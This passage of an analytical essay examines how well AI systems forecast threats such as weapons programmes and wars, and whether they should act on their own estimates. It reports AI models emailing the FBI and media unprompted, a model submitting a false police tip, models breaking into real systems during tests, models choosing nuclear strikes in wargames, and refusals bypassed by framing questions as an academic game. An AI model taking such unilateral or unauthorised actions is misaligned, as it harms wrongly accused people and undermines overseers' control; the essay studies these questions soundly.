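It also notes that some ForecastBench questions come with a prediction-market price, and that one older model's forecasts matched those prices almost perfectly. In *The copier line*, Dominus (2026) checked 527 forecasters and found none that reliably beat the price it was given. This is a reason to be careful with threat assessments, because no well-informed market sets a price on whether a state has a secret weapons programme. The superforecasters' median did not reliably beat the price either, so the finding doesn't justify preferring people.

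### The first week of the Iran war

The war that began on 28 February 2026 provided a harder test. *When AI Navigates the Fog of War* (Li, Li and Zhou, 2026) tested GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Flash, Qwen3.5 and Kimi K2.5 at 11 moments between 27 February and 6 March, giving them only the news published before each moment. The models' training had ended before the war, so their training data could not have covered it.

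The researchers asked five models 42 questions with checkable answers and allowed at least a week for each event to happen. They scored each model by subtracting its average error from 1, so a perfect forecaster would score 1 and a forecaster who always said 50% would score 0.5. The models averaged 0.72, with scores from 0.63 for GPT-5.4 to 0.75 for Gemini and Qwen.

The AI systems did best on economic effects, such as how gas prices would change after Qatar stopped production, with an average score of 0.79. They averaged 0.61 on whether the fighting would ease and Iran would seek a ceasefire. They did worst on whether the war would spread further once nine countries were involved, where their average of 0.55 was barely better than saying 50% every time and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.35. Economic effects follow fairly regular patterns, but the spread of a war depends on what several governments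 intend, and judging intent is also the hardest part of a threat assessment.

The scores call for some caution because the scoring method rewards exaggerated confidence. If an event has a 70% chance of happening, a forecast of 70% scores 0.58 on average, while a forecast of 100% scores 0.70. Li and colleagues acknowledge that confident answers can inflate a score, so GPT-5.4 may have come last partly because its forecasts were more cautious. A forecast would also have counted as wrong if it came true after the researchers stopped checking.

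The answers from the day before the war are the closest to a real warning problem. Gemini's answer to one question described the American build-up as genuine preparation for war. Its answer to another gave a lot of weight to mediators' reports of "significant progress" in the talks and predicted that the United States would keep relying on pressure and diplomacy. The researchers had asked each question separately, so the two answers did not have to agree. GPT-5.4 also gave those reports a lot of weight, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave them much less. When asked how the conflict would end, all five models predicted a fairly quick settlement.

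### Countries that the news ignores

Models learn about the world from text, and news organisations write far more about some conflicts than others. Nemkova (2026), in *The Limits of LLM Forecasting*, counted English-language news articles for each violent event or protest in 22 countries. Israel had about 64 articles per event, more than 200 times as many as Myanmar, which had 0.29.

Nemkova then tested two models from 2024, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, on 660 cases. In each case, the models had to predict whether deaths from conflict would rise sharply in a given country over 30 days. In the main test they received only the country's name and the dates. Llama answered yes in all 210 cases from the seven least-covered countries. GPT-4o answered no in all 120 cases from the four most-covered ones (Belarus, Iran, Israel and Poland), so it missed all five escalations there.

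For comparison, Nemkova used a logistic regression, a simple statistical model, and gave it 11 figures about recent violence but not the country's name. The table shows what the published rates imply for the least-covered countries, where 53 of the 210 cases were escalations.

| | Escalations caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 | 53 | 157 |
| GPT-4o | 32 | 113 |
| Regression | 34 | 83 |

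The regression also did best over all 660 cases, on a measure that combines the share of escalations caught with the share of warnings that were correct. It scored 0.40, compared with 0.37 for Llama and 0.33 for GPT-4o, which is the same score that answering yes every time would have earned.

These results are weak evidence of what current systems can do. Both models are old, and a forecaster who knows only that the country is Somalia and the month is May can do little more than state a base rate. The regression had recent death tolls. In a second test, Nemkova gave the models counts of violent events and protests from earlier months, and their overall scores fell to 0.25 and 0.17. This result is more worrying, but the counts did not include deaths, which the models had to predict.

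The study is more useful as a warning about what a model does when it has little evidence. Both models based their judgments on the country rather than on the particular month. Threat assessments made this way would always rate a notorious state as dangerous and never detect when a quiet one began to prepare an attack. People can miss this failure of discrimination if they test a model mainly on famous conflicts.

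### Correcting overconfidence

Calibration is easier to repair. In *Are LLMs Ready for Conflict Monitoring?*, Muki and Owolabi (2026) tested four small models that anyone can download on reports of violence in Nigeria and Cameroon. The models classified events that had already happened, for example as a battle or an attack on civilians, and did not forecast new ones. They were overconfident in both countries.

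The researchers measured how often answers at each level of confidence had been correct, then replaced the models' stated confidence with that rate. On average, the models' Brier scores fell by 27.7% for the Cameroonian reports and by 17.2% for the Nigerian ones. For the Cameroonian reports, any confidence below 80% from one model, Llama 3.2, became about 15% after correction. A simpler method that scaled all the figures by a single factor barely improved the scores.

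A government could use the same method on an AI system's political forecasts, but the method needs many cases with known answers. Muki and Owolabi had 1,000 reports from each country, while an agency may see only a few dozen suspected weapons programmes in a generation. The corrections also differed between two neighbouring countries, so a correction based on elections or border clashes might not suit nuclear programmes.

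The models were also sensitive to wording. When the researchers inserted phrases that made one side sound illegitimate, the models changed up to 66.7% of their classifications for Cameroon and up to 34.2% for Nigeria. Two models that the researchers had trained on African conflict reports hardly changed their answers. An exile group that wants a war could exploit this sensitivity through its choice of words.

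### From the next few months to the next ten years

There is little evidence on whether success in these contests carries over to longer-range questions, such as whether a weapon will exist in ten years, because almost every test covers only a short period ahead. Even a newer conflict test, *What Drives LLM Self-Reflection?* (2026), covers only the following 14 days. A large tournament on long-term dangers took place in 2022, but the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers only 38 near-term questions that had been settled by mid-2025.

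Researchers cannot easily avoid the wait by testing models on old cases. Current models were trained on text saying that Iraq had no banned weapons in 2003, and Li and colleagues cite evidence that telling a model to ignore such information does not work reliably. Researchers could train a model only on text written before the war, but they would then be testing a different model from the one the minister would use. If they use today's models to forecast events in 2036, the models will be obsolete before anyone can check the forecasts.

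Contest scores are also of very little use for checking small probabilities, which are hard to check whoever produces them. Suppose one of 99 questions concerns an attack with a true probability of 1%, and a bot estimates 5%. If the attack does not come, the bot loses about four points on that question, or 0.04 points averaged over the contest. That is far below the margin of error, yet a fivefold overestimate could easily change a decision about whether to strike. Purely statistical models can instead put the probability too low. *Conflict Forecasting via Conformal Prediction for Markov Processes* (2026) notes that a model which learns from a country's past can give zero probability to a change that is absent from its data.

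In most forecasting contest questions, nobody is trying to fool the forecaster. Tesla, for example, publishes its delivery figures, but a state with a secret weapons programme hides it and may plant false evidence. Suppose that news of progress in talks has appeared in 90% of crises that ended peacefully and in 20% of those that ended in an attack. If the probability of an attack was 50% before such news, the news should reduce it to 18%. But if states planning an attack learn to arrange such news 80% of the time, it should reduce the probability only to 47%. A model that had learned from the earlier crises would still estimate 18%. The opponent may also have the same model, and could test different stories on it before releasing one.

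Human analysts can be misled in this way too, but when one copy of a model is misled, the other copies are as well. If three agencies each report a warning from the same model reading the same documents, a minister should count the three warnings as one, like several reports from a single informant.

Using models from different companies helps only partly. All five models in the Iran study predicted a quick settlement before the war, perhaps because they had read the same news. But Llama and GPT-4o made opposite mistakes in Nemkova's test. In Metaculus's spring contest, the top bot trailed the professionals by about 4.5 points, while small teams of good bots trailed them by about two. Adding many weaker bots made the teams worse, and in the summer contest a team of all 274 bots lost by 12 points.

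The minister also has to forecast what would happen *if* the government struck, because the threshold formula includes the share of attacks that a strike would prevent and the chance that it would provoke one. The blogger Scott Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that, about a year earlier, AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions like these. Experts told him that the systems had probably improved but were still behind the top superforecasters.

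An accurate forecast of what will happen if a government strikes can still mislead about the strike's effect. Governments tend to strike their most dangerous opponents, so attacks may be more common after strikes even if strikes prevent some of them. Researchers at the Forecasting Research Institute are using a computer strategy game to separate cause from correlation, because they can replay it from the same position and change one decision. This may show whether AI systems understand causes in general, but it will not provide the figures for a strike on Iran.

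Alexander also points out that human and AI forecasters have repeatedly underestimated how fast AI would advance, although their methods work well on most other subjects. Distant threats often depend on new technology, so a forecaster who predicts elections and interest rates well may still misjudge them.

### What AI could improve

AI systems could still improve threat assessments, mostly by doing routine work that agencies neglect. In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), de Neufville, a forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company, writes that a model can do in half an hour research that would take him a week. He thinks this speed is the main advantage of AI systems, because they can base almost every part of a forecast on past cases. An analyst could ask a model for every suspected weapons programme since 1945 and check the list, where a human team might settle for three famous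 examples. De Neufville adds that the systems are sometimes overconfident and sometimes misuse probabilities, so somebody has to check their reasoning as well as the list.

AI systems can also state a number every time, which would avoid arguments over what "a serious possibility" means. Metaculus instructs its own bots to write down how much time is left, what will happen if nothing changes, and how the answer could turn out to be no or yes before giving a probability. Agencies could copy most of this. But the instructions also tell the bots that good forecasters give extra weight to the status quo. That usually improves scores, since most things do not change in a few months, but the same approach led Israeli intelligence to predict correctly that there would be no war in the spring of 1973 and then to miss the attack that October.

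An AI system could also keep the track record that most agencies lack. It could automatically save each estimate with the documents behind it, then score the estimate when the answer is known. Each entry would have to include the model version, because a new version may have different faults.

AI systems are further from being able to update their forecasts consistently. Li and colleagues cite a study by Yuan and colleagues, which found that models usually change their forecasts too little when new evidence arrives, and do so inconsistently. One remedy would be to ask a model only for the likelihood ratio of each new report and let ordinary software apply Bayes' rule. The arithmetic would then be right, but the ratios might still be wrong, and someone would still have to notice when two reports came from the same informant.

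A model can also judge a case as if it had never read a particular report, which people find nearly impossible. An agency could run the same assessment repeatedly, leaving out a different source each time, and see how far the probability moved. In 2002 this might have shown how much the case for Iraq's mobile laboratories depended on the source known as Curveball. It would have worked only if his reports had been labelled as his, but the agencies attributed them to "multiple sensitive sources".

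## What do AI systems do with an uncertain threat, and should they act on their own estimates?

A minister can ask a language model how likely a threat is and what to do about it. If the model has access to email or the internet, it may also act on the threat before the minister has decided what to do. Researchers have tested models in both roles, mostly in invented situations.

### Models as advisers

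*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) is the largest test of models' advice on nuclear policy and covers eight American and Chinese models. It uses 151 scenarios written by experts, varying some of the wording and the country the model is advising. Each model answered every version five times, with the options shuffled each time, for a total of about 380,000 answers.

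In 25 of the scenarios, a government had to decide how strongly to intervene against another state's nuclear programme. The models could recommend no intervention, a middle level or a high level. Every model chose the middle level in most of its answers. DeepSeek chose the high level most often, in 9% of its answers. Claude almost never chose the high level and recommended no intervention in 48% of its answers.

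This advice is hard to judge because the questions had no correct answers and no human experts answered them for comparison. The models also had no option to ask for more evidence, which is often the best response to an uncertain threat. When the researchers added "none of the above" to a sample of questions outside the crisis scenarios, models chose it 39% of the time.

All five answers matched 63% of the time on the questions about another state's programme and 43% of the time in the 76 crisis scenarios. When they didn't match, a minister who asked only once might have received different advice by asking again. For 24% of the crisis questions, a model recommended a nuclear threat or strike in some runs but not in others. Some of these may have been close decisions, but a minister would want to know that too, so it is better to ask many times and see how much the answers vary.

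The researchers also added two sentences to some of the crisis questions, one stating that the state's survival was in danger and the other mentioning a strategic nuclear strike as a possible response. Together, the sentences increased the share of answers recommending a nuclear threat or strike by 8.3 percentage points for DeepSeek, 4.2 for GPT and 4.1 for GLM, with no significant increase for the other five models. Because the two sentences always appeared together, it is unclear which one caused the increases.

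A model could reasonably treat the stated danger as a fact of the scenario. But in real crises such claims often come from people who want a war, so an adviser should discount them. Every question about another state's nuclear programme included such a claim, so the benchmark cannot show how these claims affect advice on preventive strikes.

Instructions unrelated to the threat can make a larger difference. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) tested nine models as advisers in a game where only one side had nuclear weapons. When that side was already winning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40% of runs in English and in none in Japanese. Adding an instruction to reason in English raised the English rate to 93%, while an instruction to reason in Japanese gave 37%. Five of the models launched in most runs in every language. Because the game rewarded launching and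 ruled out retaliation, the results are little evidence of how models judge threats, but they do show that a recommendation can change greatly while the facts stay the same.

### Crisis games

Asking a model a single question leaves out the opponent's reaction. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises. On each turn, both sides announced what they intended to do and then chose an action, which could differ from what they had announced.

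Claude used nuclear weapons in 86% of its games, Gemini in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%. Most of this use was tactical, well short of all-out war, which occurred three times. Gemini chose all-out war once, in a scenario about fear of a first strike. In the other two cases, GPT-5.2 chose a lesser step, but the simulation turned it into all-out war under a rule that occasionally made a move more aggressive by accident.

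No model chose any of the eight options for making concessions. Opponents de-escalated after only 25% of nuclear threats and strikes. If real opponents reacted the same way, the chance of provoking an attack would be high. But the models were playing to win, and Payne had made one of the leaders inclined to take risks, so some of the aggression came from the roles.

Deadlines seemed to matter a great deal. GPT-5.2 used nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all its games with one. Some of this increase may have been sensible play, because a losing side gained nothing by waiting once the game was about to end. The games with deadlines also used different scenarios, which may explain part of the increase. Still, a minister who tells a model that the chance to strike is closing will probably get different advice, even if the evidence about the threat is the same.

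In every game about a shifting balance of power, models argued for acting before the balance moved against them. This resembles the usual argument for preventive war, but the models were partly repeating what they had read in the scenario. In one game, Claude noted that, according to the scenario, the opportunity might not come again.

They also missed attacks. In one game, Gemini made much the same mistake as Israeli intelligence in October 1973. GPT-5.2 had held back for 18 turns, and Gemini predicted that GPT-5.2 would stay below the nuclear threshold on the 19th, but it chose a nuclear campaign.

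*Age of LLM* (Ricci, June 2026) had models compete to build a nuclear weapon or conquer each other's base. Nuclear launches decided 46 of the 54 matches, and no losing model launched speculatively to guard against a possible enemy launch. Ricci warns that the game's rules largely explain this apparent restraint. Launches were secret until the end of the turn, so the losers had no warning to respond to. Any side that launched alone also won, so a model that launched early on mere suspicion would not appear among the losers.

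A threat assessment did decide one match. DeepSeek V4 Pro claimed to have the 25 units of uranium needed for a bomb and demanded a draw, though it had only 24. GLM 5.2 could not check the claim but found it credible and accepted the draw. Accepting was probably right despite the exaggeration, because DeepSeek was so close to having a bomb.

### Agents that contact the authorities

Some models have contacted outsiders about suspected wrongdoing without being asked. According to the blog post *What can be learned from scary demos?*, Claude Opus 4 sometimes emailed the media and the FBI in Anthropic's tests when its task was to produce audit logs for internal documents.

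The developer Theo Browne then built a test called SnitchBench to see whether other models would do the same. dev.ua's *Whistleblower Champion* describes the scenario, in which a model reads four internal documents from a fictional company that is falsifying drug trial results. The evidence gets worse with each document, from altered data to patient deaths. *Recreating Theo's SnitchBench with LLM* (Willison, 2025) quotes a 77.8% rate of contacting the government in a version labelled "boldly act". Neowin's *Grok 4 will always snitch on you and email the feds* reports Browne's claim that Grok 4 always did so.

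These rates show that models are willing to act, but not that they can tell when they should. The company in the scenario is guilty, so a model with good judgment and a model that reports everyone could get the same score. A test of judgment would also need innocent companies whose files look suspicious.

The test's set-up also affects whether models report people. When researchers gave models only a general command-line tool, which does not suggest sending a message, Claude Opus 4 was the only one that still contacted outsiders. Some of the documents it read also said that the AI was suspected of whistleblowing and would soon be shut down. Few real offices keep such files, so the results are weak evidence of how often models would report people in ordinary use.

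A second test, WhistleBench, measures how likely models are to pass on information without the user's approval. *Whistleblowing and the machine* (Slavkovik, Yu and colleagues, 2026) quotes the test's definition, which covers messages to a company's own legal team as well as to government agencies and the media. A mistaken message to a legal team usually does far less harm than one to an agency or the media, so a single rate for all three would not show how dangerous a model's mistakes are.

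### The false tip in Philadelphia

On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia to a real police website. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) explains that the model's task was to invent example tasks for randomly selected webpages and carry them out. The model wrote in a form that it might have information about the case. The tip was marked as spam in the website's records, and nobody forwarded it to the police.

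The report was false, but nothing in this account suggests that Claude had judged anyone to be dangerous, so the case is not evidence that AI systems overestimate threats. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists submitting sensitive forms on real websites as one of four kinds of unintended action and describes the known cases as having minimal real-world impact.

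The case does show that people who receive a report from an AI may know little about the report. The police learned what had happened only when Anthropic told them on 7 October, almost twelve weeks later. If the tip had reached a detective, it might have looked like any other message from the public.

### A thousand false reports a day

An AI system that looks for threats can produce far more false reports than true ones even if it is very accurate. Suppose it checks a million messages or laboratory orders a day, and one in 100,000 involves a real plot. If it detects 99% of the real plots and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless cases, it will report about ten real plots and a thousand harmless cases a day, so only about 1% of its reports will be correct.

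| Share of harmless cases flagged | True reports a day | False reports a day | Share of reports that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10 | 1,000 | 1% |
| 0.01% | 10 | 100 | 9% |
| 0.001% | 10 | 10 | 50% |

Whether a 1% chance is enough to act on depends on the action. Suppose an unstopped plot does 1,000 units of harm, an internal review does 1 and a police search does 100. If both responses always stop a real plot, a review is justified when the chance of a real plot is above 0.1%, and a search when it is above 10%. Reviewing all the reports would do about 1,010 units of harm a day and prevent about 9,900. A police search for every report would do about 101,000 units of harm a day and prevent no more than the reviews would.

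Combining the two is much better. Reviewers who have independent evidence, and who confirm 99% of real plots and wrongly confirm 1% of harmless cases, will pass on about ten of each. A confirmed report then has about a 50% chance of being correct, well above the threshold for a search. The reviews and searches together cost about 3,000 units a day.

But reviewing 1,010 reports at 20 minutes each would occupy about 42 people for eight hours a day. Since 99% of the reports are false, reviewers may also start to dismiss them without checking them properly, as some officials feared after the missile false alarms.

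A search for rare events can flag millions of cases for each one it is meant to find. After Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside computer systems during security tests, Anthropic searched for other cases. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), an automated scan of about 481 million transcripts flagged 9.2 million with signs of internet access, which Claude then reviewed. The search found the four incidents that Anthropic already knew about and no others as serious, or about one in every 2.3 million flagged transcripts. A broad first scan of this kind is useful only if each flag leads to a check that takes little effort.

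### Should an AI system need stronger evidence than a person?

One reason for a higher threshold is that people can plant evidence. Suppose an AI system reads the files of 1,000 companies, one of which is covering up deaths. The guilty company's files have a 50% chance of containing clear proof. A rival or prankster has also planted equally convincing fake proof in the files of one innocent company. When the system finds such proof, the chance that it is genuine is only about 33%, but a system that did not consider forgery would be almost certain that it was genuine.

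Researchers also write documents of this kind to test models, so a model that finds proof of a crime may be in a test, but assuming so would be dangerous. In the security incidents that Anthropic investigated, the instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected Claude to the open internet, and it broke into real systems.

An AI system is also less able to ask other people about what it finds. An employee who finds alarming files can phone the supplier or talk to a colleague who knows the background, but a model may have only the files themselves and no chance to return to them later.

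In principle, the possibility of forgery or missing context should lower a system's estimate of the probability of a threat, not raise the probability required before acting. A system that fully adjusted its estimate and also waited for a higher probability would count the same problems twice. But systems may not adjust enough, and a higher threshold is a rough correction for that. The contests in which AI forecasts matched human ones provide little evidence that systems adjust enough, because hardly any of the questions involved deception.

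A model's mistakes can also spread further than a single employee's, because many copies of it can run at once. The same forged file can mislead all of them, and their responses also vary by chance, as the repeated runs in the benchmark show. If each of 300 copies had an independent 1% chance of contacting the police about the same harmless file, the chance that at least one would do so is 95%. The unilateralist's curse can therefore arise even if every organisation uses the same model.

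AI systems are also less accountable than people. Someone who makes a careless accusation may lose a job or face a lawsuit, and so has a reason to check first. Slavkovik and colleagues point out that the law has not yet settled who is liable when a machine makes a wrongful report. Until it does, much of the harm from a false report falls on the person accused.

But a higher threshold means more missed attacks. Under the assumptions of the screening example, a police search is worthwhile at a 30% chance of a real plot, but a system with a 50% threshold would not request one. Slavkovik and colleagues cite the example of a smart speaker that records people plotting a terrorist attack. If a neighbour who overheard the same conversation ought to call the police, it seems wrong to let the victims die because a speaker recorded it instead.

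Sometimes there is also no time to ask a person. An AI system that detects an intruder in a power company's network may have only seconds to respond. This is a good reason to let it disconnect a computer, which an engineer can reconnect later, but a much weaker reason to let it attack the intruder's network or fire a weapon. In the American false alarms of 1979 and 1980, officers needed several minutes to compare their screens with the sensors. A machine that responded within seconds to the screens alone would have relied on false data.

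Automation can also create the time pressure that seems to justify it. If two hostile states both let machines respond within seconds, each has less time to find out whether the other's move was a mistake.

The arguments for a higher threshold are therefore strongest when an action is hard to reverse and affects people outside the organisation, and weak when the action is an internal report that a person will check.

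### Reporting, refusing and acting outside

The published rules for AI systems likewise depend less on how probable the threat is than on whether the system reports a concern to someone in its organisation, refuses to help, or acts outside the organisation without permission.

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) sets out the values and behaviour that Anthropic wants its models to have, and the company uses it in training. The January 2026 version lets Claude raise concerns, decline a task, or report through an authorised channel. It says that reporting severe misconduct to outsiders without permission could be right in principle, but asks Claude to rule this out for now because Claude's judgment is not yet good enough, mistakes could do serious harm, and society has made no arrangements for such reports.

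OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec. *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes a "chain of command" for deciding which instructions a model should follow when they conflict. Under the October 2025 version of the Spec (OpenAI, 2025), models should consider which actions depend on assumptions about the user's intentions, and ask when those intentions are unclear. It also covers third parties who mislead a model, for example by hiding instructions in a website. Models may not take on goals that nobody has given them, including enforcing the law or morality.

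Anthropic and OpenAI both rule out unauthorised action against a suspected wrongdoer, but for different reasons. Anthropic's reasons are mostly about present conditions, so they would weaken if models became better judges and society set up a way to handle reports from them. OpenAI's rule is about whose goals a model should serve, so better threat assessments would not weaken it.

Refusing usually requires less evidence than reporting someone, because a mistaken refusal deprives the user of some help, while a mistaken report can harm an innocent person. But refusing does not stop a threat, and people can often get around a refusal. Touchent found that several models, Claude Sonnet in particular, refused to answer direct questions about whether to launch a nuclear strike but answered once he presented the decision as a move in an academic game.

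Slavkovik and colleagues would allow more reporting than either company. They propose that reports about the organisation that makes or runs an AI system go first to its own compliance office, then to an independent auditor, then to a regulator. Their example is websites that collect personal data after a user has refused consent. Software could check the records, tell the company, and go to an auditor if nothing changed. This is a good case for machine reporting because the records can show whether the company broke the rule, so nobody has to guess its intentions.

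The proposal is less convincing for uncertain threats. It requires a report to be coherent and consistent with reliable evidence, but it sets no minimum probability, and a competent forgery would pass. It also lets an AI system skip the compliance office in urgent cases. A system that wrongly predicts an attack may also classify it as urgent, so the exception would apply to some of its worst mistakes. Sending urgent reports to the compliance office and the auditor at the same time would save as much time and let one correct the other.

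Governments have made a narrower promise. According to Jensen and colleagues, seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, all except Israel and North Korea, have said in some form that humans will stay in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. The promise doesn't cover conventional strikes on suspected weapons programmes. It also allows leaders to rely on a model's advice, so a leader who approved whatever the model recommended would keep the promise even though the decision to strike would depend on the model's estimate.
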